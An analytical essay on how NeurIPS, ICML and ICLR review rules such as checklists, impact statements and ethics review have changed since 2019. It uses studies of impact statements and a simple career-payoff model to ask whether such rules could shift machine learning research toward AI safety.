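# Can changes to conference review norms steer machine learning research toward safety?

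## How machine learning conferences review papers and which rules they changed

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most current AI systems are built with it. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three most influential general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year. Volunteers review full papers, and the conference publishes the accepted ones in the permanent record, much as journals do in other sciences.

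Since 2019, the organisers of all three conferences have added rules that address more than whether a result is correct and new. They have asked authors to complete checklists on research practice and describe how their work might affect society, and they have recruited ethics reviewers. Similar rules might raise the standing of AI safety research, which tries to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm. To judge whether they would, we first need to know what the existing rules did.

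### Why acceptance matters

A paper at one of these three meetings is often the most important line on a machine learning researcher's CV, whereas in many sciences a conference talk is a minor one. Hiring committees at universities and company laboratories look for these papers, many supervisors expect doctoral students to have some before graduating, and grant applicants list them as proof of a track record.

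Conferences treat acceptance as a credential. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR counted authors as qualified to review only if they had at least one earlier paper at ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or an equivalent journal. For 2027, each person may be an author on at most one ICLR submission where no author has a paper at a listed major venue.

ICLR 2026 accepted 5,343 of 19,809 submissions, or about 27%, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, a third-party tally. With places this scarce, authors will fill in almost any form the organisers require, which gives the organisers their leverage.

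### From submission to decision

Each year's cycle starts with a call for papers, which sets out topics, deadlines and rules. It is issued by the program chairs, the few researchers who run the scientific side of that year's meeting. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* gave 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for decisions. Authors submit papers without their names and do not learn who reviews their work. The organisers can reject a paper without full review, usually because it breaks a rule on length, format or anonymity. Paper Copilot counted 903 of these desk rejections at ICLR 2026.

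Most reviewers have submitted papers of their own. For each submission, ICML requires one author to serve as a reviewer, unless no author qualifies or all who qualify are already serving. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organisers then assign the papers. ICML aims for three reviews of each paper.

Reviewers for NeurIPS 2026 score each paper from 1 to 4 on four main criteria (quality, clarity, significance and originality), then give an overall score from 1 to 6 and rate their own confidence (NeurIPS, 2026). Significance matters most for which subjects succeed, because NeurIPS tells reviewers to consider whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them. A reviewer who thinks a subject is marginal can give a paper a low significance score without finding any error in it. Reviewers also say whether the paper adequately addresses its limitations and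 implications, and they can raise an ethics flag, which sends the paper to specialist reviewers for advice.

An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher, oversees a batch of papers. At NeurIPS, the area chair reads the reviews, tells the authors in a first assessment what could still change the outcome, and leads the discussion after the authors reply. The area chair then agrees on a decision with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs and tries to keep their standards consistent. The program chairs discuss the proposed decisions and can intervene. NeurIPS also warns area chairs that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't."

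ICML follows much the same pattern on a shorter schedule. In 2026 it planned to take papers until 28 January and notify authors on 30 April. ICLR is more open, since anyone can read its submissions and reviews during the discussion, and rejected papers stay public afterwards. NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

### The rule changes since 2019

The first new rule concerned reproducibility, meaning whether another team can repeat the work and get the same result. In 2019 NeurIPS had authors answer a reproducibility checklist when they submitted, with questions such as how many times they had run each experiment and whether they had provided their code.

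A year later, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2020 required an impact statement in every paper, covering both good and bad outcomes. In answer to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) explained that the statement did not count toward the page limit, that authors could write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, and that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement. The organisers reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds related to its methods, data or purpose, whatever its scientific merit.

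NeurIPS required the separate section for one year. In March 2021 the next program chairs announced that a checklist would replace it, in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). NeurIPS (2021) described the checklist as consolidating the effort begun in 2020. Authors had to comment on a range of research practices, including whether their data contained personal information or might encode bias against a protected group.

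ICLR took a lighter approach. Authors must acknowledge its code of ethics when they submit, and the conference, which last reviewed the code in August 2020, can refuse work that violates it. But ICLR's *Author Guide* for 2022 only encouraged authors to add an ethics statement and a reproducibility statement, each of which could be up to a page long without counting toward the page limit.

ICML borrowed from NeurIPS twice. In 2023 it published paper guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist. These were looser than a full checklist because ICML told authors to check their papers against the questions but did not tell them to submit answers. It also asked reviewers to take the guidelines into account. ICML did not mention an impact statement in that year's call for papers.

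ICML introduced that requirement in 2024. In *ICML 2024*, the program chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, listed a mandatory statement and an ethics review committee among that year's new features, and said they wanted to bring ICML closer to the practice at ICLR and NeurIPS. NeurIPS had by then not required a separate section for three years, but ICML repeated the core sentence of the 2020 NeurIPS rule word for word. It also gave authors a stock reply they could copy, which acknowledged many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here."

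The table gives the year of the conference. ICLR authors submit in the autumn of the year before.

| Conference year | Venue | What the organisers asked for | How binding it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | NeurIPS | Reproducibility checklist | Part of the submission process |
| 2020 | NeurIPS | Impact statement | Required, though theorists could write "not applicable" |
| 2021 | NeurIPS | Paper checklist in place of the separate statement | Required |
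| 2022 | ICLR | Reproducibility statement and ethics statement | Optional |
| 2023 | ICML | Self-check against guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist | A factor for reviewers to consider |
| 2024 | ICML | Impact statement | Required, but the stock reply was enough in many cases |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | Paper checklist | Required, with no separate impact section |
| 2026 | ICML | Impact statement | Required, with the stock reply still available |
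| 2026 | ICLR | Ethics and reproducibility statements | Optional |
| 2026 | ICLR | Account of any significant use of large language models | Required where it applied |
| 2027 | ICLR | AI use statement | Required in every paper |

The 2026 rules differ in how much they require of authors. NeurIPS counts a discussion of possible harms toward the nine-page limit, so including one leaves less room for results. The statement required at ICML does not count toward the page limit, but authors can meet the requirement by pasting in two sentences. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward candour about limitations and harms. ICLR's clearest penalty in 2026 was for hiding significant use of language models, which risked desk rejection. ICLR did not require an ethics statement.

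### Reporting, conduct and topic choice

A review rule might change what researchers report, how they do their work, or what they choose to study. Suppose a team runs each experiment five times but reports only the average. If a checklist question prompts the team to report the spread as well, its reporting changes and readers learn more, but the research stays the same.

*Conduct* is how researchers do the work. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticize them. A team changes its conduct when it replaces a withdrawn collection of face photographs with another dataset.

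*Topic choice* is which questions researchers choose to study. A doctoral student who had planned to make image classifiers faster might instead study how to detect deception by a language model.

If more papers mention the consent of the people in their data after a conference introduces a checklist, reporting has changed, but the researchers' conduct may not have. They may have been asking for consent all along, or they may have learned to include a sentence that reviewers like to see. To establish a change in conduct, someone would have to look at the datasets, the consent forms or the payments.

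Most of the rules in the table concern reporting. The codes of ethics also cover conduct, including wages, consent and the safe release of models. None of these rules directs authors toward particular subjects. The NeurIPS code prohibits some work, such as research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal and research that builds on or facilitates illegal activity, but prohibiting one subject does little to draw researchers to another.

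### What would count as an effect

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose the outcome is the share of papers that report error bars, which show how uncertain a measured result is. Nobody can observe what that share would have been in the same year without the rule, so every study needs a substitute for that number.

The simplest stand-in for what would have happened without the rule is the year before. In an invented example, the share at one conference rises from 40% to 70% after it adopts a checklist, so a before-and-after comparison puts the checklist's effect at 30 percentage points. At a second conference with no checklist, the share rises from 40% to 60% over the same period. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves (70 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 10 points. Omitting a comparison group can produce errors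 like this 20-point difference. Even the 10-point estimate is right only if the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the checklist.

It is hard to find a good comparison group for measuring the effect of a conference rule. Organisers generally applied each rule to all authors at once, so there was no exempt group at the same meeting. They also tended to change several things together. In 2020 NeurIPS introduced the impact statement, an early round of desk rejections and a requirement that authors declare recent rejections elsewhere. ICML introduced its own impact statement in the same year as a track for position papers. A change in the papers of either year could therefore have more than one cause.

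Another conference can serve as the comparison only until it adopts the rule, and the rules spread. *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, from the language processing conference NAACL, drew on the NeurIPS checklist in 2022. Researchers also carry habits between conferences. A laboratory that starts recording how much computing it uses for NeurIPS in May will probably have those records for ICLR in September, and a paper that one conference rejects often goes to the next with its improvements intact.

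Meanwhile, the field was changing quickly for other reasons. Large language models changed what people studied and brought in many newcomers. ICLR says rapid growth in submissions has strained its review system. When submissions grow that fast, the number of papers on almost any subject can rise while that subject's share of accepted papers falls.

Authors also choose where to submit. If those who resent an impact statement requirement go elsewhere, a conference's papers will look more responsible even though no individual has changed. Outsiders see mainly the accepted papers at NeurIPS and ICML, so they also cannot easily tell whether authors wrote differently or reviewers selected differently. This is easier to study at ICLR, which keeps a public archive of rejected papers.

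Asking a randomly chosen half of authors for a statement, then comparing the two halves, would remove much of the difficulty of measuring the requirement's effect. NeurIPS already experiments on its own review process, and for 2026 it planned to let reviewers use a language model on some papers and not others. Randomizing at the submission deadline would be much less useful for studying topic choice, since by then authors have picked their question and done most of the work. To detect an effect on topics, researchers would have to announce a rule well in advance and follow people over several years.

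### Safety research and ethics research

AI safety research is work on aligning, interpreting or securing capable AI systems to guard against misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. Aligning a system means getting it to do what its developers and users intend, and interpreting it means working out what happens inside it. One example of safety research is a test of whether a model behaves worse when it is given cues that nobody is watching. AI ethics research is work on the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. An example is an audit of a hiring tool for racial bias.

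Researchers dispute where AI ethics ends and AI safety begins. Methods for interpreting a model, for example, can help expose bias in a loan decision or a hidden goal in an autonomous agent. Some ethics researchers object that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from people AI is already harming. Some safety researchers answer that the worst outcomes deserve priority because nobody could undo them. Others see little sense in the split, since both groups study systems that do things their makers should not want.

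Counting safety papers by the conferences' subject headings would give numbers that depend on how the organisers group topics. In 2020 NeurIPS put AI safety, fairness and accountability, and privacy together under "Social Aspects of ML". Its 2026 list has "Socio-technical aspects of AI" and no heading for safety. ICML's "trustworthy machine learning" heading did not include the word "safety" in 2024, but by 2026 it did, alongside fairness, privacy and robustness.

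In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to address risks directly associated with their methods, data or applications, but lets them leave aside risks from general-purpose methods that other people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". An author who builds a hiring algorithm therefore has to discuss discrimination, while one who finds a cheaper way to train every kind of model can reasonably argue against discussing catastrophic misuse or loss of control, though many safety researchers consider these the most important risks.

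## Why a review rule might change research, and why it might not

### The proposal to have reviewers ask about harm

Two years before NeurIPS first required impact statements, twelve computer scientists urged reviewers across computing to demand something similar. They belonged to a new group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. In *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first posted online in March 2018, they complained that computing papers describe the good a new technology might do and leave out the harm. They compared this to medical researchers reporting a treatment's benefits but not its side effects.

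The group wanted reviewers to require every paper and grant proposal to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative." Authors would have to support their claims about these impacts, usually by citing research or reputable journalism. As a starting test of what was reasonable, the group suggested that a paper should address any relevant harm that had received a lot of press coverage. In many fields, reviewers could apply the idea to the next paper they received without waiting for organisers to change the rules.

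Reviewers would judge how well a paper described its harm, but would not reject it for being harmful. One of the group's examples is a paper on predicting illness from people's social media posts. Reviewers would reject it if it described the benefits of early diagnosis but left out privacy and insurance discrimination. If it discussed those problems rigorously, a conference could publish it even if authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good. The group was stricter about grants because it saw no reason for taxpayers to fund research likely to hurt them.

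Hecht and colleagues expected disclosure to affect earlier decisions too. A researcher who knows she must write about low pay on crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for money, has a reason to design a platform that still works when pay is higher. They also expected research that reduces harms to become more attractive. Their most direct proposal for influencing topic choice was for the field to judge researchers on the projects they choose. Someone who kept choosing harmful projects would then struggle to get a job, tenure or promotion, as a plagiarist does. Conferences can't impose this because universities and companies make those decisions.

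The proposal drew a combative response. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) quotes an online commenter who wrote, "Engineers are not philosophers." Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student working on software that follows a person from one camera to the next, told Axios that bad actors can always misuse new technology and that researchers cannot control them. Hecht and colleagues had already pointed out that authors routinely predict benefits, which are just as uncertain as harms. That is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can foresee harm, but it does not address Zheng's point about control. An author may correctly predict a misuse and have no way to stop it, in which case the statement informs readers without changing the research.

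NeurIPS adopted the disclosure requirement in 2020 but not the threat to reject papers over a poor statement. Hecht and colleagues had foreseen that some authors would write boilerplate, and thought even that would be better than no statement.

### Expected benefits and harms

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, assessed the NeurIPS requirement while it was still new. They grouped its possible benefits under four headings:

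- **Anticipation.** Researchers know the technical limits of their methods, so they may spot a likely use or failure before regulators do.
- **Action.** Policymakers can respond sooner, other researchers can work on a fix, and the authors themselves may change direction.
- **Reflection.** Authors who regularly think about consequences may come to choose different research agendas.
- **Coordination.** A large collection of statements lets readers see which risks the field agrees on and where it is divided.

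Better reporting alone could produce much of the anticipation and coordination. Action also requires someone to read a statement and respond to it, and reflection requires authors to take the exercise seriously.

Prunkl and colleagues were at least as interested in what could go wrong. Statements might be vague, biased or too speculative. A few paragraphs by people with no training in social science might trivialize the subject by suggesting that anyone can work out a technology's social effects just before a deadline. Readers might feel falsely secure if authors listed minor risks and missed a major one. Researchers who found writing statements pointless might turn against responsible research in general, and the community might split along political or institutional lines.

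An author with three hours left before the deadline will probably spend them on the paper's results rather than its impact statement, especially if the statement hardly affects acceptance. Authors at companies also have an incentive to discuss only risks that do not threaten their employer's business.

Prunkl and colleagues drew evidence from older forms of oversight. Universities and hospitals use ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, to approve research on human subjects before it begins. These boards have a much narrower task than predicting effects on society, yet studies have found that their decisions vary widely. Conference committees have struggled too. In 2015 SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, considered a paper that had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long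 debate, the committee published it with a note about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues concluded that such oversight can suffer when a field has not yet agreed on its norms.

A British research council tried something closer to an impact statement when it asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health or social risks of their work. Very few wrote about environmental effects, and none wrote about future effects on society. Most kept to smaller matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had lacked guidance. Those who considered wider risks had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This suggests that authors who are required to discuss risks but given no help will write about the ones they already know how to manage.

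### Review comes after the research

Conference reviewers see a project after the data are in and most of the experiments are finished, while ethics boards and funders act before it starts. In *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported impact statements at every conference but warned that they would be counterproductive if they became an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived work. It wanted researchers to consider the consequences of their work before starting and choose their methods accordingly. It suggested, for example, that they publish their expected results and social effects in advance, much as many psychologists now register a study's hypothesis before running it.

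Interviews with researchers support the concern about timing. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of them mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said it was important to consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so proactively. They considered consequences when a grant application, ethics board or conference required it. One doctoral student said that conference statements may prompt people to think about society while writing, but not while designing studies.

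Authors seldom redo finished work, even when a reviewer raises a specific complaint. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) tracked 446 ICLR submissions that had received an ethics flag, been rejected or withdrawn, and later been resubmitted or published elsewhere. Authors made no visible change related to the concern in 217 of these papers and mainly changed the wording in 153. Only 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or the removal of personal identifiers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. The study would have missed any project that was abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

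Even if review comes too late to change one project, it could influence the next, because researchers write many papers. Of the 18 people who told Do and colleagues about unintended consequences of their own work, 13 described how the experience had affected later decisions. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a project. However, these people were reacting to real users and critics, and writing a paragraph of speculation for a conference may not influence researchers as much.

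Some institutions review a project's risks before it reaches a conference. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, 2022) describes Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which requires AI researchers applying for funding to identify risks to society and explain how their research design will reduce them. At that stage, an applicant can still choose different data or drop the idea.

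### A simple model of topic choice

Suppose a researcher is choosing between a capabilities topic, which would make AI systems better at some task, and a safety topic. The researcher cares only about career rewards and compares

payoff = (chance of acceptance × career value of an accepted paper) − cost of the work.

The numbers in this example are invented. A paper on either capabilities or safety takes effort worth 15 points and earns 100 points if accepted. Reviewers accept 25% of capabilities papers and 20% of safety papers.

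| Situation | Capabilities payoff | Safety payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 × 100 − 15 = 10 | 0.20 × 100 − 15 = 5 |
| Every author writes a statement that costs 0.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| No statement, but safety's chance of acceptance rises to 0.28 | 10 | 0.28 × 100 − 15 = 13 |

The statement lowers the payoff from both topics slightly and equally, so the gap stays at 5 and the researcher still chooses capabilities. To close the gap, the statement would have to lower the payoff from capabilities work by 5 more than the payoff from safety work, which is a third of the cost of the whole project. An equal reduction could even decrease the amount of safety research. A safety specialist who could get a payoff of 4.8 outside research would leave if the statement lowered their payoff from research from 5 to 4.5.

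Raising a safety paper's chance of acceptance above 0.25 would reverse the order. So would cutting a capabilities paper's chance below 0.20, or persuading employers to value capabilities papers at less than 80. Hecht and colleagues hoped hiring committees would make roughly this last change for harmful work.

The model so far leaves out the difficulty of changing subject, which evidence from other sciences suggests is large. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for research on particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of funding. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the size of the budget. Machine learning researchers may find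 it easier to change subject, since many need only computers and data, but they still have to learn a new literature and find new collaborators.

Suppose switching to safety reduces an established capabilities researcher's payoff for the first safety paper from 13 to 9. Staying in capabilities is then better for a single paper. A new doctoral student, who has no old subject to give up, still gets 13. The reduction applies only to the first paper, so switching becomes worthwhile for the established researcher if the higher acceptance chance will last for at least two papers. A one-year experiment would therefore attract mainly newcomers, while a lasting rule might also attract established researchers.

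Authors can also relabel what they already do, which is easier than changing subject. Someone who makes image classifiers more accurate could add a few paragraphs about reliability and submit the work as safety research. If relabeling subtracts 1 from the payoff and reviewers accept the label, the payoff is 0.28 × 100 − 15 − 1 = 12. For the established researcher, this is higher than the payoff from keeping the old label (10) or changing subject (9).

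Relabelled papers also compete for places with the work the rule was meant to help. Suppose 100 safety papers are submitted for 28 places, and the organisers do not add places. After about seven relabelled papers are submitted as well, the chance of acceptance falls from 0.28 to 0.26 and relabelling stops being worthwhile. By then, the advantage of real safety work over capabilities work has shrunk from 3 to about 1.

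People also choose topics because they find them interesting, their supervisor has funding, or they think the work matters. The reflection that Prunkl and colleagues hoped for could therefore still affect their choices. If writing impact statements led someone to place a personal value of more than 5 on doing safety research, that person would switch even though the career rewards had not changed. The model cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

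### What the evidence should show

If the model is roughly right, requiring the same paperwork from everyone should change reporting most and topic choice least. Authors can add a paragraph in an afternoon. Near the deadline, they can also change a few of their practices, such as which data they release, but they cannot easily collect the data again or start another project. If research shifted toward safety topics at a conference that requires statements, with no similar shift at conferences that do not, that would be evidence against this prediction and in favour of reflection.

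Enforcement should increase compliance, particularly with rules that reviewers can check. A reviewer can see that a section is missing but has to take the authors' word that they obtained consent. Threatening to reject papers could therefore produce many more completed forms but only a small change in conduct. Some authors might also take risky work elsewhere. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought this a minor danger because researchers need recognized publications to advance.

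Special tracks and prizes can change the chance of acceptance or the career value of work on a particular subject, so they are more likely to affect what researchers choose to study. They could also just lead researchers to relabel existing lines of work. Comparing the papers with their authors' earlier work would help show whether the questions and methods are new. Timing would help too, because relabelled papers can appear at the next deadline, while a researcher who has changed subject may need a year or more to produce one.

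## What authors wrote in impact statements and what they said about writing them

If requiring the same paperwork from everyone mainly changes reporting, the effect should be easy to see at NeurIPS in 2020. Nearly two thousand papers that year included an impact statement, and few would have discussed social effects otherwise. Birhane and colleagues found that only a small fraction of 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers addressed potential harms or the needs of society, as summarized in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024). It is harder to tell whether the impact statements were any good, or whether writing them made researchers do anything differently.

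### The first year of required statements

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) extracted the impact statement from each of the 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was lower, at 138 words, because a few statements were very long. The shortest were just "Not applicable".

Papers that were not accepted probably included impact statements less often than published ones. The NeurIPS 2020 program chairs reported that about 9% of submissions had no impact section and that most had a section of about 100 words. NeurIPS made authors add any missing statement before it published their paper, which is partly why every published paper has one.

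To find out how many authors had used the "not applicable" option, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had tried to write an impact statement. They then sorted the 361 shorter statements by hand. Of these, 74 were ambiguous. Some authors implied that no statement applied to them and then mentioned a real-world use, while others wrote only that their method "brings risk". The team counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185, or 10% of all papers.

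Counting every ambiguous statement as an attempt would lower the opt-out rate to 7%, and counting them all as opt-outs would raise it to 11%. The 60-word rule could affect the rate more, because an author who wrote 70 words explaining why a theorem has no social consequences would count as having taken part.

Authors opted out in a quarter of theory papers and 24% of papers on optimization, the study of how to find the best solution to a mathematical problem, but in only 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on social aspects of machine learning. Average statement length followed the same pattern, rising from 117 words in theory to 211 in social aspects. Still, three-quarters of theory papers included some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had given their authors an easy way to opt out.

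The team counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", excluding negated uses, to see whether authors favoured good news. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered synonyms of "limitation" by 1.3 to 0.6.

Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy. An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare probably means it as a benefit but uses none of the listed words. A minor inconvenience also counts as much as mass surveillance, and authors could raise both totals by repeating the instruction to discuss "positive and negative outcomes". Length is no better a measure of quality. A 40-word warning that a medical model fails on children would be more useful to a hospital than 300 words on the general benefits and risks of AI.

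*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, had by far the longest statement, at 4,337 words, about 26 times the mean. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had joined mainly to analyse these questions, and the paper listed who had worked on threats, fairness and ethical impacts. The paper won one of that year's best paper awards.

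The GPT-3 statement shows how much a team can do with unlimited space and specialist staff. The team ran its own analyses for the statement, so it comes closer than most to being evidence of what researchers do. But the text doesn't show whether OpenAI would have run them without the NeurIPS rule. The statement was also not typical of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, where the average statement was 340 words long with GPT-3 included and 223 without it.

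Authors also disagreed about what NeurIPS wanted. Some covered only effects on their technical field. Others covered only new harms, or only harms that might occur within about six months, and a few wrote about reproducibility instead. Ashurst and colleagues partly blame the limited official guidance. They also suspect that some authors confused the requirement with the "broader impacts" section of a grant application, which is meant to advertise benefits.

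### Which effects authors discussed

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements from the same conference. The first author sorted passages into themes, revising the themes as she went, and the other two met with her periodically to check the groupings. They stopped when further statements added little new.

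| Theme | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Generalizability | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency, which machine learning researchers already value, was the most common theme. Some authors explained how a faster method would save energy or make a tool affordable to more people, but others treated speed as a social benefit in itself. Some authors used "bias" to mean discrimination and others used it to mean a statistical error, and in some statements Nanayakkara and colleagues could not tell which. The share of authors who discussed discrimination was therefore probably below 24%.

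Reading the statements by hand confirmed that they focused more on benefits than harms, as Ashurst and colleagues had found by counting words. Some authors listed only benefits. Others described benefits at length and added a short caveat at the end, for example that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might occur, usually in terms no more specific than "immediate" or "long-term".

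Neither loss of control nor catastrophic misuse appears among the themes. Authors who wrote about robustness in dangerous settings typically used examples such as self-driving cars. Ashurst and colleagues counted the word "safety" 202 times, about half as often as "privacy", but their count does not separate uses about road accidents from uses about misaligned AI. These omissions were unsurprising in 2020, when few researchers worked with systems capable enough to make such risks seem close. Because of them, though, the statements did little to expose the field to the concerns of AI safety research.

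Later statements in language processing papers followed a similar pattern. Karamolegkou and colleagues collected 1,580 ethics statements from the 2022 and 2023 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which encourages but does not require them. Most contained disclaimers, such as assurances that the authors had paid their annotators fairly or followed the ACL's code of ethics. In more than a third, authors identified no ethical issue. The harms authors named most often were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxic language and environmental damage. Misinformation came up more in 2023 than in 2022, possibly because language models had become widely available.

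The same team asked 200 people what worried them about language technology. Members of the public mentioned unemployment, over-dependence, and losing control of the models. Professionals mostly named concerns already in the ACL statements. The team recruited people through social media and mailing lists, so the answers may not represent either group, but they suggest that open-ended questions lead researchers to repeat the harms their field already recognises. Organisers who want authors to discuss catastrophic risks would probably have to ask about those risks.

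Software can process more statements than people can read, but it can make the same mistakes as simple word counts. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested four openly available language models from 2024. In one statement, the authors wrote that they foresaw no significant harm and that their work protected users' privacy. Three of the models listed privacy among the statement's ethical concerns, and one of those also listed "significant harm". Newer models would probably do better, but anyone using them to track statements over time would still need to check a sample by hand.

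### Who authors held responsible

In 2021, NeurIPS encouraged but did not require authors to discuss negative impacts. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact". They found impact statements in 768 papers, or 33%.

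Within a year, most papers no longer discussed societal impact. The search could have missed discussions that used other words, although the team read a dozen of the papers it hadn't flagged and found none. The drop suggests that many authors had written their 2020 statements only because they had to. But making statements optional may not explain the whole drop, because NeurIPS also asked authors to concentrate on harms and began counting the discussion toward the page limit. It allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use that page for results.

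The team then coded a random sample of 231 statements from 2021 to see how authors handled responsibility for harm. In 14%, authors warned about malicious users, who might make fake videos or spy on people. In 18%, they warned about using the method in settings it was not designed for. Both warnings can be useful, but they attribute the harm to something outside the research. In another 8%, authors said that theoretical work had no social impact.

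Authors who named someone to deal with a problem often chose one of these:

- **Practitioners.** Authors asked whoever applied the method to take "care" or use "caution", usually with little advice on how.
- **The subfield.** In a paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, the authors acknowledged that clustering can raise fairness and privacy problems but said their own work added no new ones.
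- **Future researchers.** Authors called for more study of a risk before anyone used the method in the real world.

Passing on responsibility can be reasonable. A mathematician who proves a general result cannot supervise every hospital that later relies on it, and someone who knows the hospital's patients will be better at spotting certain dangers. Liu and colleagues accept that authors cannot foresee or prevent everything. But they worry that researchers who repeatedly describe harms as outside their control may come to believe it more firmly, so that impact statements would weaken the sense of responsibility they were supposed to build. Testing this would require asking the same researchers about their views before and after they wrote their statements.

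Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five reported that the authors had put one into practice. In one of those five papers, the authors noted the environmental impact of training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and offered a faster algorithm as a remedy. But machine learning researchers look for faster algorithms anyway, and the team may have noticed the environmental benefit only when writing the statement. Even a statement that describes a harm-reducing method is therefore weak evidence that the rule changed what researchers did.

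### Required and optional statements in music research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from two conferences with different rules on ethics statements, as well as 25 prominent papers on generating music. The International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) gave authors an optional extra page for ethics. New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME), a conference on instruments and performance, required a statement.

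The table sets their results beside the figures for NeurIPS.

| Papers | Rule | Share with a statement | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required | 100%, including the 10% that opted out of a discussion | Median 138 words |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged | 33% | Median 113 words in the main text |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 28% | Median 148 words |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers | Required | 98% | Often one paragraph |
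| 25 prominent music papers | Varied by venue | 52% | Median 147 words |

NIME required a statement, and 49 of its 50 papers included one, compared with 37 of 133 at ISMIR. But NIME had asked about funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, and many authors wrote a single paragraph that kept closely to those topics. ISMIR's smaller set is more informative about the risks of AI music. Of its 37 statements, 29 discussed possible ethical implications of the work, and six others said only that an ethics board had approved the project.

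The two conferences attract different people, and NIME authors often discuss ethics elsewhere in their papers, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if ISMIR adopted NIME's rule. It does suggest that authors address what a conference asks them to address. If a conference required a paragraph on, say, how a model might help someone build a weapon, nearly all authors would probably write one, with as much effort as reviewers required.

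Employers may also influence what authors leave out. Copyright infringement came up in 13 of the 29 substantive ISMIR statements, but in only two of the 13 statements from the prominent papers. Twenty of the 25 prominent papers had at least one author from industry, and Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of acknowledging possible infringement. Moûsai, a paper about a music generator, reports collecting about 50,000 songs from Spotify and uses its ethics statement to argue that this was legal. These numbers are small, and company researchers may differ from other authors in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if authors avoid mentioning risks that could embarrass an employer.

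Barnett and colleagues want conferences to require a separate page for the impact statement and to publish good examples. They also suggest collecting the statement with the abstract, a week before the paper is due. Authors would then avoid writing it in the rush before the deadline, but most of the research would already be done.

### ICML's stock reply

In 2026, ICML still offers a 33-word stock impact statement. Authors may copy it word for word if the consequences of their work are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning".

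Under the coding rules of Ashurst and colleagues, the reply is short enough that a person would have to judge it, and the judgement would be hard. The reply states that consequences exist but names none, so readers of an ICML paper that contains it learn nothing from it about that particular work.

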